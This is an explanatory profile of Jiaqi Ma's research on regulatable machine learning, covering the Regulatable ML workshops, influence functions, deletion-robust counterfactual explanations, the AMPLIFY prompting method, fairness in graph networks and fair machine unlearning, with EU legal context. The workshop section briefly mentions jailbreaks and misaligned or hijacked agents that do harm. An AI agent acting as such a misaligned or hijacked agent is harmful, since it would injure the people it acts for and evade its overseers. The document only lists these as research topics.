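# Jiaqi Ma's research on machine learning that can be regulated

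## Jiaqi Ma, the Regulatable ML workshops and the estimate behind much of the research

Jiaqi Ma is an assistant professor in the School of Information Sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ma works on machine learning, in which a program (the model) learns its behavior from examples (the training data) instead of following rules written by a programmer. The law places a growing number of duties on the people who build and run such models. They may have to explain a decision, erase someone's data, treat groups alike or pay for the works used in training. In much of this research, nearly all of it with coauthors, Ma tries to turn one of these duties into something that a computer can carry out and an outsider can check. Regulatable machine learning is machine learning built so that people can both comply with legal rules and verify compliance.

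### Career and stated aims

Ma's personal website lists a bachelor's degree in engineering from Tsinghua University, a doctorate from the University of Michigan and a postdoctoral post at Harvard. Ma taught at Harvard in spring 2023 and at Illinois that autumn. The Michigan papers, most written with Qiaozhu Mei, deal with recommender systems and with graph neural networks, which are models for data that forms a network, such as citations or friendships. Google and Alibaba have used the recommender research in production, according to Ma's faculty biography at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences.

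Legal duties became a main theme in Ma's research around the Harvard years. Ma wrote three papers with Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard researcher who studies how to explain models and who later helped organize every Regulatable ML workshop. Two of the papers are about what happens when people ask a company to delete their data.

Ma's largest recent grant is for a more general topic, data attribution, which means estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behavior. The National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, gave Ma the grant, a selective CAREER award for early-career faculty, in August 2026. *Jiaqi Ma*, from the University of Illinois's Siebel School of computer science, dates the news to 12 August. *Ma receives NSF CAREER award*, from the university's School of Information Sciences, gives the amount as $660,307 over five years. Ma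 said in the announcement that researchers have "a limited understanding of how individual training examples shape a model's behavior". Ma thinks better attribution would make models more accurate, reliable and safe, and would also give "a more transparent basis for recognizing and compensating" the people whose content goes into them.

Ma makes the same case in talks, with more specific uses. *Data Attribution* (2025), a talk at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, named three: explaining a prediction by pointing to the examples behind it, finding unsafe training data, and compensating copyright holders. Ma's similarly titled colloquium at Illinois, *Data Attribution*, gave copyright and counterfactual explanations as applications. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's data that would turn a refusal into an acceptance, and Ma wanted explanations that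 remain valid when the underlying data shift. Ma also named robustness and efficiency as the technical difficulties of attribution.

The emphasis of Ma's research has shifted toward data. The research statement on Ma's website, from about 2024, begins its list of questions with how to "operationalize regulatory principles such as explainability, fairness, privacy", and how to address copyright. The university's 2026 summaries put data first, describing work on attribution, on cleaning and generating training data, and on how data mediate the social effects of AI. That last area now includes payment for data and machine unlearning, which updates a trained model to resemble one never trained on the deleted data, without full retraining. In October, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Jiaqi Ma receives AICE grant* (2026) announced a $90,000 grant that has no legal component.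 It funds a method that uses a small amount of clean data to guide a language model's learning from a much larger and noisier set.

On the social network Bluesky, Ma (2025) invited papers for the third workshop "at the intersection between AI safety and regulatory frameworks". Ma takes no position in any of these statements on catastrophic risk from AI or on a particular AI law.

### Rules that nobody can check

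The organizers said they held the workshops because governments were writing rules for algorithms and data, and machine learning research was not producing the means to follow them. Regulatable ML (2024) calls translating the rules into algorithms "highly non-trivial", and the principles behind the rules may conflict.

A lending model illustrates both problems. An engineer who has to make the model fair must first choose a formula for fairness, and statutes rarely supply one. If the formula compares ethnic groups, checking it requires a record of each applicant's ethnicity. Privacy law directs companies to avoid collecting that kind of data, so a company can get into trouble under privacy rules for doing what it needs to do under fairness rules.

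The fullest account of the idea comes from a group that did not include Ma, although its first author, Xudong Shen, helped organize the first workshop. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection". They argue that engineers must design AI systems with regulation in mind if society wants to regulate them. To assess engineers' progress, they examined two checklists that governments use when buying AI, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*. They sorted the technical requirements into seven groups, including checks on the training data, privacy, and how people and systems work together. Within each group, they distinguished between what experts can already verify, what needs new technical work, and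 what no technical work will settle.

Their treatment of individual decisions is an example of this sorting. Canada's directive requires "a meaningful explanation" for people when an automated system refuses them a benefit. Once someone has defined a distance between applicants, software can find the nearest hypothetical applicant the model would have accepted, and the difference between that applicant and the real one is a kind of explanation. Choosing the distance is harder. Race and postal code are correlated, for example, and it is unclear whether a measure of similarity should preserve that correlation. If the hypothetical applicant resembles nobody in the training data, the model might also accept someone a human loan officer would still reject. What counts as "meaningful" depends on whether the person is contesting a loan, a diagnosis or a benefit, and Shen and colleagues leave that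 question to other disciplines.

They assumed that qualified experts would be available to do the checking, so hiring more auditors would not fix the shortfall they describe. The choice of checklists is a weaker point, since both concern purchases by public bodies, though Shen and colleagues argue that the same technical criteria appear in rules for private companies. One of the unsolved problems they list, establishing whether a particular training example led to a particular output, is close to the subject of Ma's CAREER award. They wrote in 2023 that this was feasible for small models but in its very early stages for large ones.

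### Three editions of the workshop

The first workshop, Regulatable ML (2023), took place in New Orleans on 16 December 2023 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Sandra Wachter gave a keynote on the European Union's plans for governing AI, Rayid Ghani gave one on designing systems that regulators can work with, and Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave another. The talks chosen from submitted papers leaned toward copyright, privacy and fairness. One examined whether copyright can be reduced to privacy, another presented a language model that isolates legally risky text in a separate store, and a third described a way to detect which texts a model had trained on. Other papers covered trade-offs between fairness, privacy and accuracy, and the monitoring of medical devices after sale. The main exception to this focus was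 a talk on governing biological design tools.

Those worries had become central by the second edition, held in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now campaigns on AI risk, spoke on why and how to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Peter Henderson of Princeton spoke on the difficulty of regulating general-purpose systems before release. The panel included people from Singapore's media and technology regulator and from the Canadian and US AI safety institutes. In Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2024), the organizers still asked for algorithms to implement the right to explanation, the right to privacy and the right to be forgotten. They also asked for work on auditing and, last on the list, on regulation to prevent catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence.

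The program for that year, Ma, Agarwal and colleagues' *Regulatable ML*, has more than forty papers on varied topics. Some belong to the older agenda, such as one on a cryptographic proof that a decision tree is fair, which anyone can verify without seeing the tree. Xiwen Wei, Guihong Li and Radu Marculescu studied whether removing explicit content from an image generator introduces bias, a case where two duties could conflict. Other papers covered methods for verifying international AI agreements, identifiers for AI systems, and liability for harm by AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by running code or sending messages.

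By the third edition, held in San Diego on 7 December 2025, Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025) was mostly about agents and audits. The organizers asked for defenses such as sandboxing (running a system in a closed environment) and tests modeled on the conformity assessments in the EU's AI Act. They suggested independent third-party audits and "safety labels", and asked who should be liable when a misaligned or hijacked agent does harm. They also asked for work on the "AI Scientist", a proposal for models that reason about the world and state their uncertainty but do not act in it. Bengio returned to speak about that proposal in *Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI* (2025), and Yarin Gal gave the talk *Hallucinations, jailbreaks, and beyond* (2025). Caruana, Chen and colleagues discussed regulation, open science and global power in the panel *The AI Wars* (2025).

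The submitted talks had the same focus. Huang, Kholkar and colleagues' *Contributed Talk Session 1* (2025) included a method for turning written policies into real-time guardrails for agents, and Lee, Feng and colleagues' *Contributed Talk Session 2* (2025) included a paper on governing agents through user interfaces. Some talks still covered the older subjects. The second session included a case study of how data owners can refuse to let developers train on their images and text, and Gary Howarth of NIST gave an invited talk on privacy, *Observations at the Intersection of Privacy and Machine Learning* (2025).

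It is hard to judge how much of this change the organizers caused, because a workshop program depends on what people submit, and the whole field turned toward large models and agents in these years. A call for papers from nine or ten organizers is also not a statement of Ma's own opinions.

Ma is listed first among the ten organizers of the 2023 workshop in *Regulatable ML*, by Ma, Agarwal and colleagues, and first again in 2024, when Ma gave the opening remarks. NeurIPS (2025) lists Chirag Agarwal of the University of Virginia first and Ma second for the third edition, where Agarwal moderated the panel. The order of names is weak evidence of who did the work, but it suggests that Ma led the first two editions and shared or handed over the lead in the third.

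The preliminary list of 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for December 2026 does not include a fourth Regulatable ML workshop. The conference had 454 valid proposals, so the organizers could as easily have been turned down as have decided to stop, and an edition at another conference is still possible. The list does include a third workshop on data attribution and provenance, the subject Ma's own research has moved to.

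### Two legal rights and one estimate

Two rights recur throughout this research. The right to explanation is a person's claim to learn why an automated decision went against them. Computer scientists often interpret it to include learning what would change the decision, such as how to get a loan after being refused. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not promise such advice in entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right to be forgotten has a firmer legal basis. Under laws such as the GDPR, a person can require an organization to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as when another law requires the organization to keep the records.

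A company can easily erase a person's row from a database, but a model that has already trained on the row keeps a trace of it in its internal numbers. To honor the deletion fully, the company would need the model it would have had without that person's data. Switching to that model may make explanations the company gave to other people untrue. Someone who wants to pay a songwriter for their contribution to a music generator might start by asking how the generator would differ without their songs. All of these problems involve comparing the existing model with the one that would have resulted had one example been missing.

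Some notation makes the comparison exact. A model has parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ. For each of the n training examples, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on example i. The training loss is the average of these:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

Training searches for the parameters θ̂ that minimize L. The gradient gᵢ lists the slope of ℓᵢ at θ̂ for each parameter and gives the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest. At θ̂ the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, since otherwise some small step would lower the average loss. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of L at θ̂. It measures curvature, or how steeply the training loss climbs as the parameters move away from θ̂.

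Leave-one-out influence is the change in a model's output after retraining without one training example. Measuring it directly for all n examples requires n more training runs, which is infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train. An influence function is a formula that estimates the same quantity from gradients, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change an estimate.

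The derivation is short. Give example i a little extra weight ε in the training loss. The new best parameters satisfy

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + gᵢ = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ. Example i has a weight of 1/n in the average to begin with. Removing it means setting ε to −1/n, and the parameters then shift by about

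(1/n)H⁻¹gᵢ

The sign makes sense because training on example i keeps the parameters from moving in the direction that increases its loss. Removing the example shifts them in that direction, further where the training loss is flat and less where it curves sharply. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of a model output gives the change in that output.

The formula can be tested on an ordinary average, where retraining by hand takes a few seconds. For the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, with one parameter θ and half the squared error as the loss, ℓᵢ(θ) = ½(θ − xᵢ)², the average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 10. The gradient for the number 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The estimated effect of removing 30 is (1/5) × (−20) = −4, which would lower the mean to 6. The mean of the four remaining numbers is 5, so the true change is −5.

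The error comes from the Hessian, which still includes the curvature that the fifth number contributed. For a mean, the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so it is 25% larger with five numbers and about 0.1% larger with a thousand. The estimates also rank the numbers correctly by effect, which is what matters for many uses of data attribution. Removing 2 raises the mean by an estimated 1.6 and an actual 2, and both figures are smaller than the corresponding effects of removing 30.

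The estimate works much less well for neural networks. The derivation assumes that training reached an exact minimum and that H has an inverse, and neither is usually true for large networks. For a model with a billion parameters, H also has a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store, so practical methods replace it with a cruder approximation and lose some accuracy. Cheating is another possible problem. At the 2024 workshop that Ma and colleagues organized, Chhavi Yadav, Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri presented *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. Such manipulation is a serious matter if the attributions are to decide who gets paid.

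Even a perfect estimate of a single training example's influence may be close to zero. Gordon (2026) reported in August, in *When AI art has no author*, that MIT researchers had found that images from generators with very large training sets often have no traceable source among the training images. Removing individual images from the training data did not change what the generators produced. If a model learned what a lighthouse looks like from a thousand similar photographs, the leave-one-out influence of each may be close to zero, even though the model could not depict one if all thousand were removed.

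## Explanations that survive data deletion, and explanations that improve language models

A bank's lending model usually trains on far less data than an image generator, so one customer's record can affect whether somebody else gets a loan. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant and explains that an income $5,000 higher would have been enough. The applicant finds a job that pays $5,000 more. Meanwhile, a few former customers ask the bank to erase their data, and the bank retrains its model on the remaining records. The new model requires an income $6,000 above the applicant's original one, so the bank refuses them again, although they did what it advised.

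The usual way of computing counterfactual explanations leaves applicants exposed to this. Let x stand for the facts in an application, such as income and debts, and f(x) for the model's score, with the bank approving any score of zero or more. For an applicant x₀, software solves the problem

minimize ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) ≥ 0

where ‖x − x₀‖, the distance between the real application and the altered one, stands in for the cost of making the change. Any change beyond the minimum adds cost, so the solution normally has a score of almost exactly zero. Applicants who follow the advice have no margin for error, and a slight shift in the model can turn their approval back into a refusal.

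### How few deletions it takes

In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) generated advice for people with below-median scores, then searched for training examples whose deletion would invalidate as much of it as possible. Their main experiments used records of 21,790 US law students and a dataset on home-equity loans. One of their algorithms tries deleting each example alone, keeps the most harmful deletion, retrains the model and repeats.

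According to their abstract, removing two examples could invalidate up to 95% of the advice. The paper is inconsistent about the number of examples. The list of contributions gives one, and the main experiment gives five for linear models and roughly nine for an idealized, very wide neural network. All of these are upper ends of a range, for deletions that the researchers chose in order to do harm. Random deletions did far less harm, but even nine people are very few in a dataset of thousands.

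Pawelczyk and colleagues also worked out that, in linear models, the most influential records belong to people who are unlike the rest of the training set and whose outcomes the model predicts badly. Leaving the 15 most influential examples out of training from the start helped only a little, lowering the share of invalidated advice by up to six percentage points.

### How ROCERF allows for deletions in advance

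Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed no new way of generating advice. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, did, in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML to which Satyapriya Krishna and Ma contributed equally. Their method, ROCERF, looks for the cheapest advice that would still work after any k people had withdrawn their data. The bank sets k from a rough estimate of how many requests to expect. If f_w is the model retrained after a particular set of deletions w, the problem becomes

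minimize ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f_w(x) ≥ 0 for every way w of deleting k of the n examples

Checking this constraint by retraining is infeasible, because there are about eight trillion ways to delete five records out of a thousand, and each would require training a separate model.

ROCERF avoids the retraining with the influence function. For each training example i, it computes

aᵢ(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

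where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the applicant's score with respect to the model's parameters, and H and gᵢ are the Hessian and the example's gradient, as before. Deleting example i changes the score by about aᵢ(x)/n, and a negative value means that the deletion hurts the applicant. In this approximation the effects of several deletions simply add up:

f_w(x) ≈ f(x) + (1/n) Σ aᵢ(x), summing over the deleted examples

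This removes the need to check all eight trillion combinations. The worst set of k deletions is the k examples with the lowest values of aᵢ(x), which a computer can find by sorting. If the advice survives those deletions, then according to the estimate it survives any other k deletions too. Pawelczyk and colleagues had proved that finding the worst set is NP-hard for models in general, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always works. ROCERF avoids this difficulty only because it treats the effects as additive.

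Take a model with 100 training examples and a bank that expects two deletions. The applicant's proposed change would bring the score to 0.05, enough for approval today. The two most harmful examples have values of −4 and −3, so the estimated worst-case score is

0.05 + (−4 − 3)/100 = −0.02

and the advice fails. If those two values stayed the same, the applicant would need a change that brought the score to at least 0.07. In practice the values depend on x, so the software has to recompute and sort them for each change it considers. It can calculate the expensive part, H⁻¹gᵢ, once and reuse it for every applicant.

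To find the smallest change that passes, ROCERF minimizes the distance plus a penalty equal to a weight λ times the square of any shortfall in the worst-case score. When λ is small, the solution stays close to the applicant's present situation and fails the constraint. The algorithm doubles λ until the solution passes, then searches between the last weight that failed and the first that passed, so that the applicant does not have to change more than necessary.

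Krishna and colleagues proved a guarantee for regularized logistic regression, a simple model that scores an applicant by a weighted sum of their features and discourages large weights. The advice remains valid after every possible deletion of k examples, and its cost exceeds that of ordinary advice by at most

kC/(n‖θ̂‖)

where C is a constant that does not depend on n, and ‖θ̂‖ measures the size of the model's weights. For a fixed number of deletions, twice as much training data halves the bound. If deletion requests grow in proportion to the customer base, the bound does not shrink.

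The proof assumes that features and weights stay within fixed limits, that k is small and that a solution exists. It also requires the worst-case score to exceed a small positive margin, δ, to allow for error in the influence estimate. A similar theorem covers some nonlinear models, but it requires, among other things, that the Hessian be invertible at every parameter setting. Krishna and colleagues concede that neural networks are unlikely to meet these conditions.

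### Random deletions on three datasets

Krishna and colleagues tested the method on German Credit (1,000 borrowers), COMPAS (18,876 US defendants, with bail as the outcome) and Adult (demographic and job records of 48,842 people). They generated advice for everyone in a test set who had been rejected by the model. They then deleted a random 0.5% to 5% of the training data, retrained the model, and measured how much of the advice still led to acceptance. They repeated this 100 times for each deletion rate.

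With logistic regression, ROCERF's advice stayed 100% valid in almost every setting, while every competing method lost substantial validity in at least some settings. The closest competitor was ROAR, which protects advice against small arbitrary changes in a model's parameters. The table gives the average size of the change advised, measured as distance.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary search | ROAR | ROCERF |
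|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| German Credit | Neural network | 1.18 | 3.84 | 2.76 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.97 | 1.09 | 3.07 |
| Adult | Neural network | 1.00 | 4.07 | 4.06 |

For logistic regression, the counterfactuals were about 65% farther from the original inputs than those from an ordinary search on German Credit, and 10% to 12% farther on the two larger datasets. That fits the theorem, since protection should add less distance when there is more data.

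The neural network results are much less clear. ROCERF was the most reliable method on COMPAS, but its advice required almost three times as much change as ROAR's. On Adult, the two were about equal in both validity and the amount of change required. On German Credit, all the methods reached 100% validity once enough data had been deleted, probably because the model had changed so much that it accepted nearly everyone. Only 27 people in that test set had needed advice to begin with. Krishna and colleagues also computed ROCERF's advice from a simple linear model fitted to each network's behavior near each applicant, rather than from the network itself.

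These tests do not check the guarantee, because the theorem covers the worst possible deletions and a random sample will almost never include them. ROCERF was configured for deletions of only 0.5% of the data, yet its advice for logistic regression mostly remained valid when ten times as many records were deleted, which suggests that random deletions are mild. Krishna and colleagues also set δ, the safety margin that the proof relies on, to zero. A harder test would run the search by Pawelczyk and colleagues against ROCERF's advice. Real deletion requests probably fall between random and worst-case, since the people who ask for erasure are not a random sample but are not trying to stop others from getting loans either.

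ROCERF also places the burden of possible deletions on the applicant, who must do more than the current model requires even though the deletions may never happen. It gives no protection if the bank retrains for another reason, such as a recession. A bank could instead promise to honor its advice for six months regardless of what happens to the model, which would require nothing extra of the applicant.

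### What the law requires

Krishna and colleagues treat the right to explanation as a right to usable advice, which the GDPR does not promise. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the regulation requires companies to explain individual decisions at all. The phrase "meaningful information" appears both in the articles on what a company must tell people in advance and in Article 15, on what it must tell them on request. AI Laws' *Right to explanation* recounts that some have argued the phrase must mean the same thing in both places, so a general description of the system would be enough. But Article 15 grants a right of access, which the EU's Court of Justice had already distinguished from the duties to inform people in advance.

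The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

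The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it supports the researchers' choice of format. But the Court was suggesting one way to help people understand and challenge a past decision. An explanation that pointed to the applicant's age might well be acceptable, even though nobody can change their age. The press release also doesn't mention any duty to keep the advice valid for a later model. When retraining makes an explanation obsolete, the applicant has a real grievance. Krishna and colleagues assume that the bank has also violated the applicant's right to explanation, but that is far from clear.

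Companies that only supply credit scores cannot easily escape these duties by leaving the final decision to someone else. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

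The EU's AI Act contains a more explicit right. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have relied on a system on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

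Article 86 appears to be in force already. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). The amending law that took effect in July moved many of the Act's rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it postponed only three sections of Chapter III (Council of the EU, 2026), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 may still have little practical effect for now, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The amended Act also largely exempts systems already in use before the later date unless their design changes significantly (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Finally, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds less as the Court reads more into the GDPR.

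### AMPLIFY and explanations as a teaching aid

Ma's other paper on explanations with Krishna and Lakkaraju, *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023), uses explanations to make language models more accurate and is not motivated by a legal duty. At the time, people often taught a model a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives. Adding written reasoning to each example, called chain-of-thought prompting, often helped, but somebody had to write the reasoning. The paper's method, AMPLIFY, generates a substitute automatically.

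It starts with a small proxy for the large model, because computing the explanations requires gradients. These take a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters, and outsiders can't get them if the developer keeps the model closed. Krishna and colleagues used GPT-2 and BERT, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, as proxies. They then collected questions that the large model had answered wrongly and favored those on which the proxy was most confidently wrong.

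For each of these questions, the software calculates how strongly each word moves the proxy toward the correct answer. The usual score multiplies the gradient for a word by the numbers that represent the word inside the model. The five highest-scoring words go into a fixed sentence stating that they are important clues to the answer. For a positive film review, the words might include "great" and "amazing". The final prompt contains several questions, each with its clue sentence and correct answer, followed by the new question.

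Krishna and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, including spotting sarcasm, judging what caused an event and recognizing logical fallacies. GPT-3 averaged 67.2% with AMPLIFY, 58.0% with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.8% with examples that gave only answers. GPT-3.5 averaged 72.7%, 62.9% and 60.8%. The largest gains were on sarcasm, where GPT-3 rose from 52.7% to 80.5%. GPT-3.5 gained only about two points on common-sense questions. On school mathematics problems, AMPLIFY scored 27.4% and chain-of-thought prompts scored 43.5%, since a list of important words is little help with a calculation in several steps. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

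It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the explanations. When Krishna and colleagues chose the example questions at random but kept the clue sentences, the averages fell to 59.3% and 62.0%, only one to three points above prompts with answers alone. Most of the gain seems to have come from choosing hard examples. Krishna and colleagues did not test the same hard examples without the clues, which would have separated the two effects.

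### Helpful explanations need not be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led a model to its output. AMPLIFY's clues could hardly be faithful to GPT-3, because they come from a different and much weaker model. On a task about humorous changes to the names of artists and films, GPT-2 scored 26.9% even after training for the task, barely better than guessing. With clues from GPT-2, GPT-3's score still rose from 64.0% to 78.6%. The clues do not explain GPT-2's own mistakes either, because the software computes them for the correct answer, not the one GPT-2 gave.

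Krishna and colleagues also compared the usefulness of explanations with their faithfulness. They measured how much the proxy's output changed when they altered the words each explanation marked as important, then built prompts from the examples whose explanations did best on this test. These prompts averaged 64.3% for GPT-3 and 69.7% for GPT-3.5, about three points worse than prompts built from the proxy's most confident errors. The gap is small and the test measures faithfulness only to the proxy, but the result is evidence that the most faithful explanations are not necessarily the most useful.

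This hardly matters for raising test scores. It does matter to a refused borrower, because the Court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and a plausible list of factors from another model would not provide one. Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that they can be checked. ROCERF's advice for neural networks also comes from a simplified stand-in, but anyone with access to the real model can enter the altered application and see whether the model accepts it.

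## Fairness between groups and the deletion of personal data

Ma studied fairness in models of networks before the papers on legal rights. In a citation network, for example, each scientific paper is a node and each citation is a link between two nodes. People have labeled a few papers by subject, and the model has to predict the subjects of the rest. A graph neural network typically averages each node's features, such as the words in a paper, with those of its neighbors. It may repeat the averaging to include information from nodes two or more links away. It then predicts a label from the averaged features.

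### Accuracy far from the labeled nodes

*Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) examines why a graph neural network may work worse for some nodes than for others. Nodes with similar averaged features tend to have the same label, and the model makes similar predictions for them. The model is therefore more likely to be right about a node whose averaged features resemble those of a labeled example than about one whose features don't.

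Write zᵢ for the averaged features of node i. The distance between a group of nodes and the labeled nodes is

d = max over j in the group of (min over labeled i of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖)

or how far the group's most isolated member is from its nearest labeled node. The theorem states that, with high probability,

error on the group ≤ error on the labeled nodes + O(cKd + r)

Here K is the number of possible labels, and c limits how quickly the label probabilities can change with the features. The error on the labeled nodes also counts predictions that were only narrowly right. The remainder r shrinks as more nodes are labeled, but cKd shrinks only if some of the newly labeled nodes are closer to the group.

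The proof needs strong assumptions. Each labeled node must represent a separate, equal-sized cluster of the group, and randomly drawn models must rarely do much worse on the group than on the labeled nodes. The second assumption is close to part of the conclusion. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and a higher bound does not prove a higher error, so the experiments matter more.

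Ma and colleagues tested four graph neural networks on three citation networks, with 20 labeled papers per subject. They sorted 1,000 test papers into five equal groups by distance and repeated the experiment 40 times. Accuracy fell with distance in every case except for the APPNP model on the Cora dataset. They found similar declines on two networks of Amazon products and on two much larger datasets. The number of links to the nearest labeled paper also predicted accuracy on the smaller networks, but a paper's connectedness usually did not.

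The choice of labeled examples can cause a different kind of harm. The researchers took 15 of the 20 labeled papers for one subject from the best-connected tenth of the network, and 15 of the 20 for each other subject from the least-connected tenth. The graph networks then wrongly assigned more papers to the subject with the better-connected examples.

These groups consist of papers and products sorted by distance, so the results don't show that any model treats people unequally by race or sex. An accuracy gap also differs from a violation of equalized odds, a fairness standard that requires the true positive rate to be the same across groups, and likewise the false positive rate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay. The model refuses 20 people in group A who would repay and approves 20 in group B who would default. It makes no other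 mistakes, so it is 80% accurate for both groups. But someone who would repay has a 60% chance of approval in group A, compared with 100% in group B.

### A penalty that ties people together

Deletion requests can make a model less fair. When a group withdraws a lot of data, the model has fewer examples of that group and may perform worse for its members, which gives more of them a reason to leave. In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2024), Oesterling, Ma, Flavio Calmon and Lakkaraju looked for a way to delete people's data from a model trained to be fair, without retraining it.

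They took an existing fairness penalty. Let sᵢ be the model's score for person i, and let the two groups have n_a and n_b members. The penalty is

F = [(1/(n_a n_b)) Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)]²

where the sum covers every pair with i in one group, j in the other and the same true outcome for both. If people who repaid their loans score higher in one group than in the other, F rises. Training minimizes the usual prediction loss, plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² to keep the weights small, plus γF, where γ sets how much fairness counts.

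F is only a substitute for equalized odds. It compares scores instead of decisions, and it adds up the pairs for both outcomes before squaring. A gap in favor of group A among people who repay can therefore cancel a gap in favor of group B among people who default.

Most unlearning methods with proofs assume that each person contributes a separate term to the loss, which the software can subtract. The penalty breaks this assumption because it squares a sum over pairs of people from different groups. If one group has 600 people and the other has 400, each member of the larger group appears in 400 pairs, and squaring the sum multiplies the terms for those pairs by the terms for all the others.

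### The corrected update

Oesterling and colleagues compute what the deletion does to the whole loss. Let D be the full dataset, D′ the data without person n, and ℓₙ that person's prediction loss. Define

Δ = ∇ℓₙ + λθ̂ + γ[n∇F(D) − (n − 1)∇F(D′)]

The terms in square brackets are the correction for the penalty. Training left the total gradient at zero, so after the deletion the gradient of the remaining loss is −Δ. One step of Newton's method, which uses curvature to jump toward a minimum, then gives

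θ⁻ = θ̂ + H⁻¹Δ

where H is now the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining data. This is close to the influence function, except that H no longer includes the deleted person. For the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the influence function estimated that removing 30 would lower the mean by 4. The Newton step gives −20/4 = −5, which is exactly right. It is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as F is, so the only error here comes from the prediction loss.

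That small error could still reveal that a deletion took place. To hide the error, the company adds a term bᵀθ to the loss, where b is a list of random numbers, which makes the trained model partly random. The company has to add this term during the original training, so it cannot apply the full method to a model it has already trained without the noise.

The first theorem says that the unlearned and retrained models are then hard to tell apart. For any set of possible models W,

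Pr(unlearned model in W) ≤ e^ε Pr(retrained model in W) + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. A smaller ε requires more noise, which costs accuracy.

The amount of noise also depends on how large a gradient the Newton step leaves behind. The theorem's limit on that gradient is proportional to

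(2g + 8(n − 1)‖θ̂‖/n_a²)²

where g caps the gradient for one person (it is 1 for logistic regression) and n_a is the size of the deleted person's group. With 10,000 people and ‖θ̂‖ = 1, the limit is about 25 times higher for someone from a group of 100 than for someone from a group of 5,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest, or needs the most noise, for small minorities.

The second theorem concerns the equalized odds difference, which averages the gaps between the groups in true and false positive rates. In the loan example, both gaps are 40 percentage points, so the difference is 0.4. The theorem shows that the unlearned model's difference can exceed the retrained model's only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Two linear models with nearly equal weights give different predictions only for people close to the dividing line, and the proof assumes that people are not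 too concentrated there. The theorem does not limit how unfair the retrained model can be.

### Tests on three datasets

Oesterling and colleagues used logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and HSLS, a survey of US high school students, grouping people by race. They deleted a random 1% to 20% of the training data and repeated each test five times. The unlearned model's equalized odds difference stayed close to that of fair retraining, though the match became less precise as deletions increased. The model was also fairer than those produced by three earlier unlearning methods, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the earlier methods started from models trained without the fairness penalty.

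The loss in accuracy was small. After a random 5% deletion, fair unlearning scored 64.6% on COMPAS, 81.9% on Adult and 71.3% on HSLS, compared with 65.2%, 81.7% and 72.4% for ordinary retraining.

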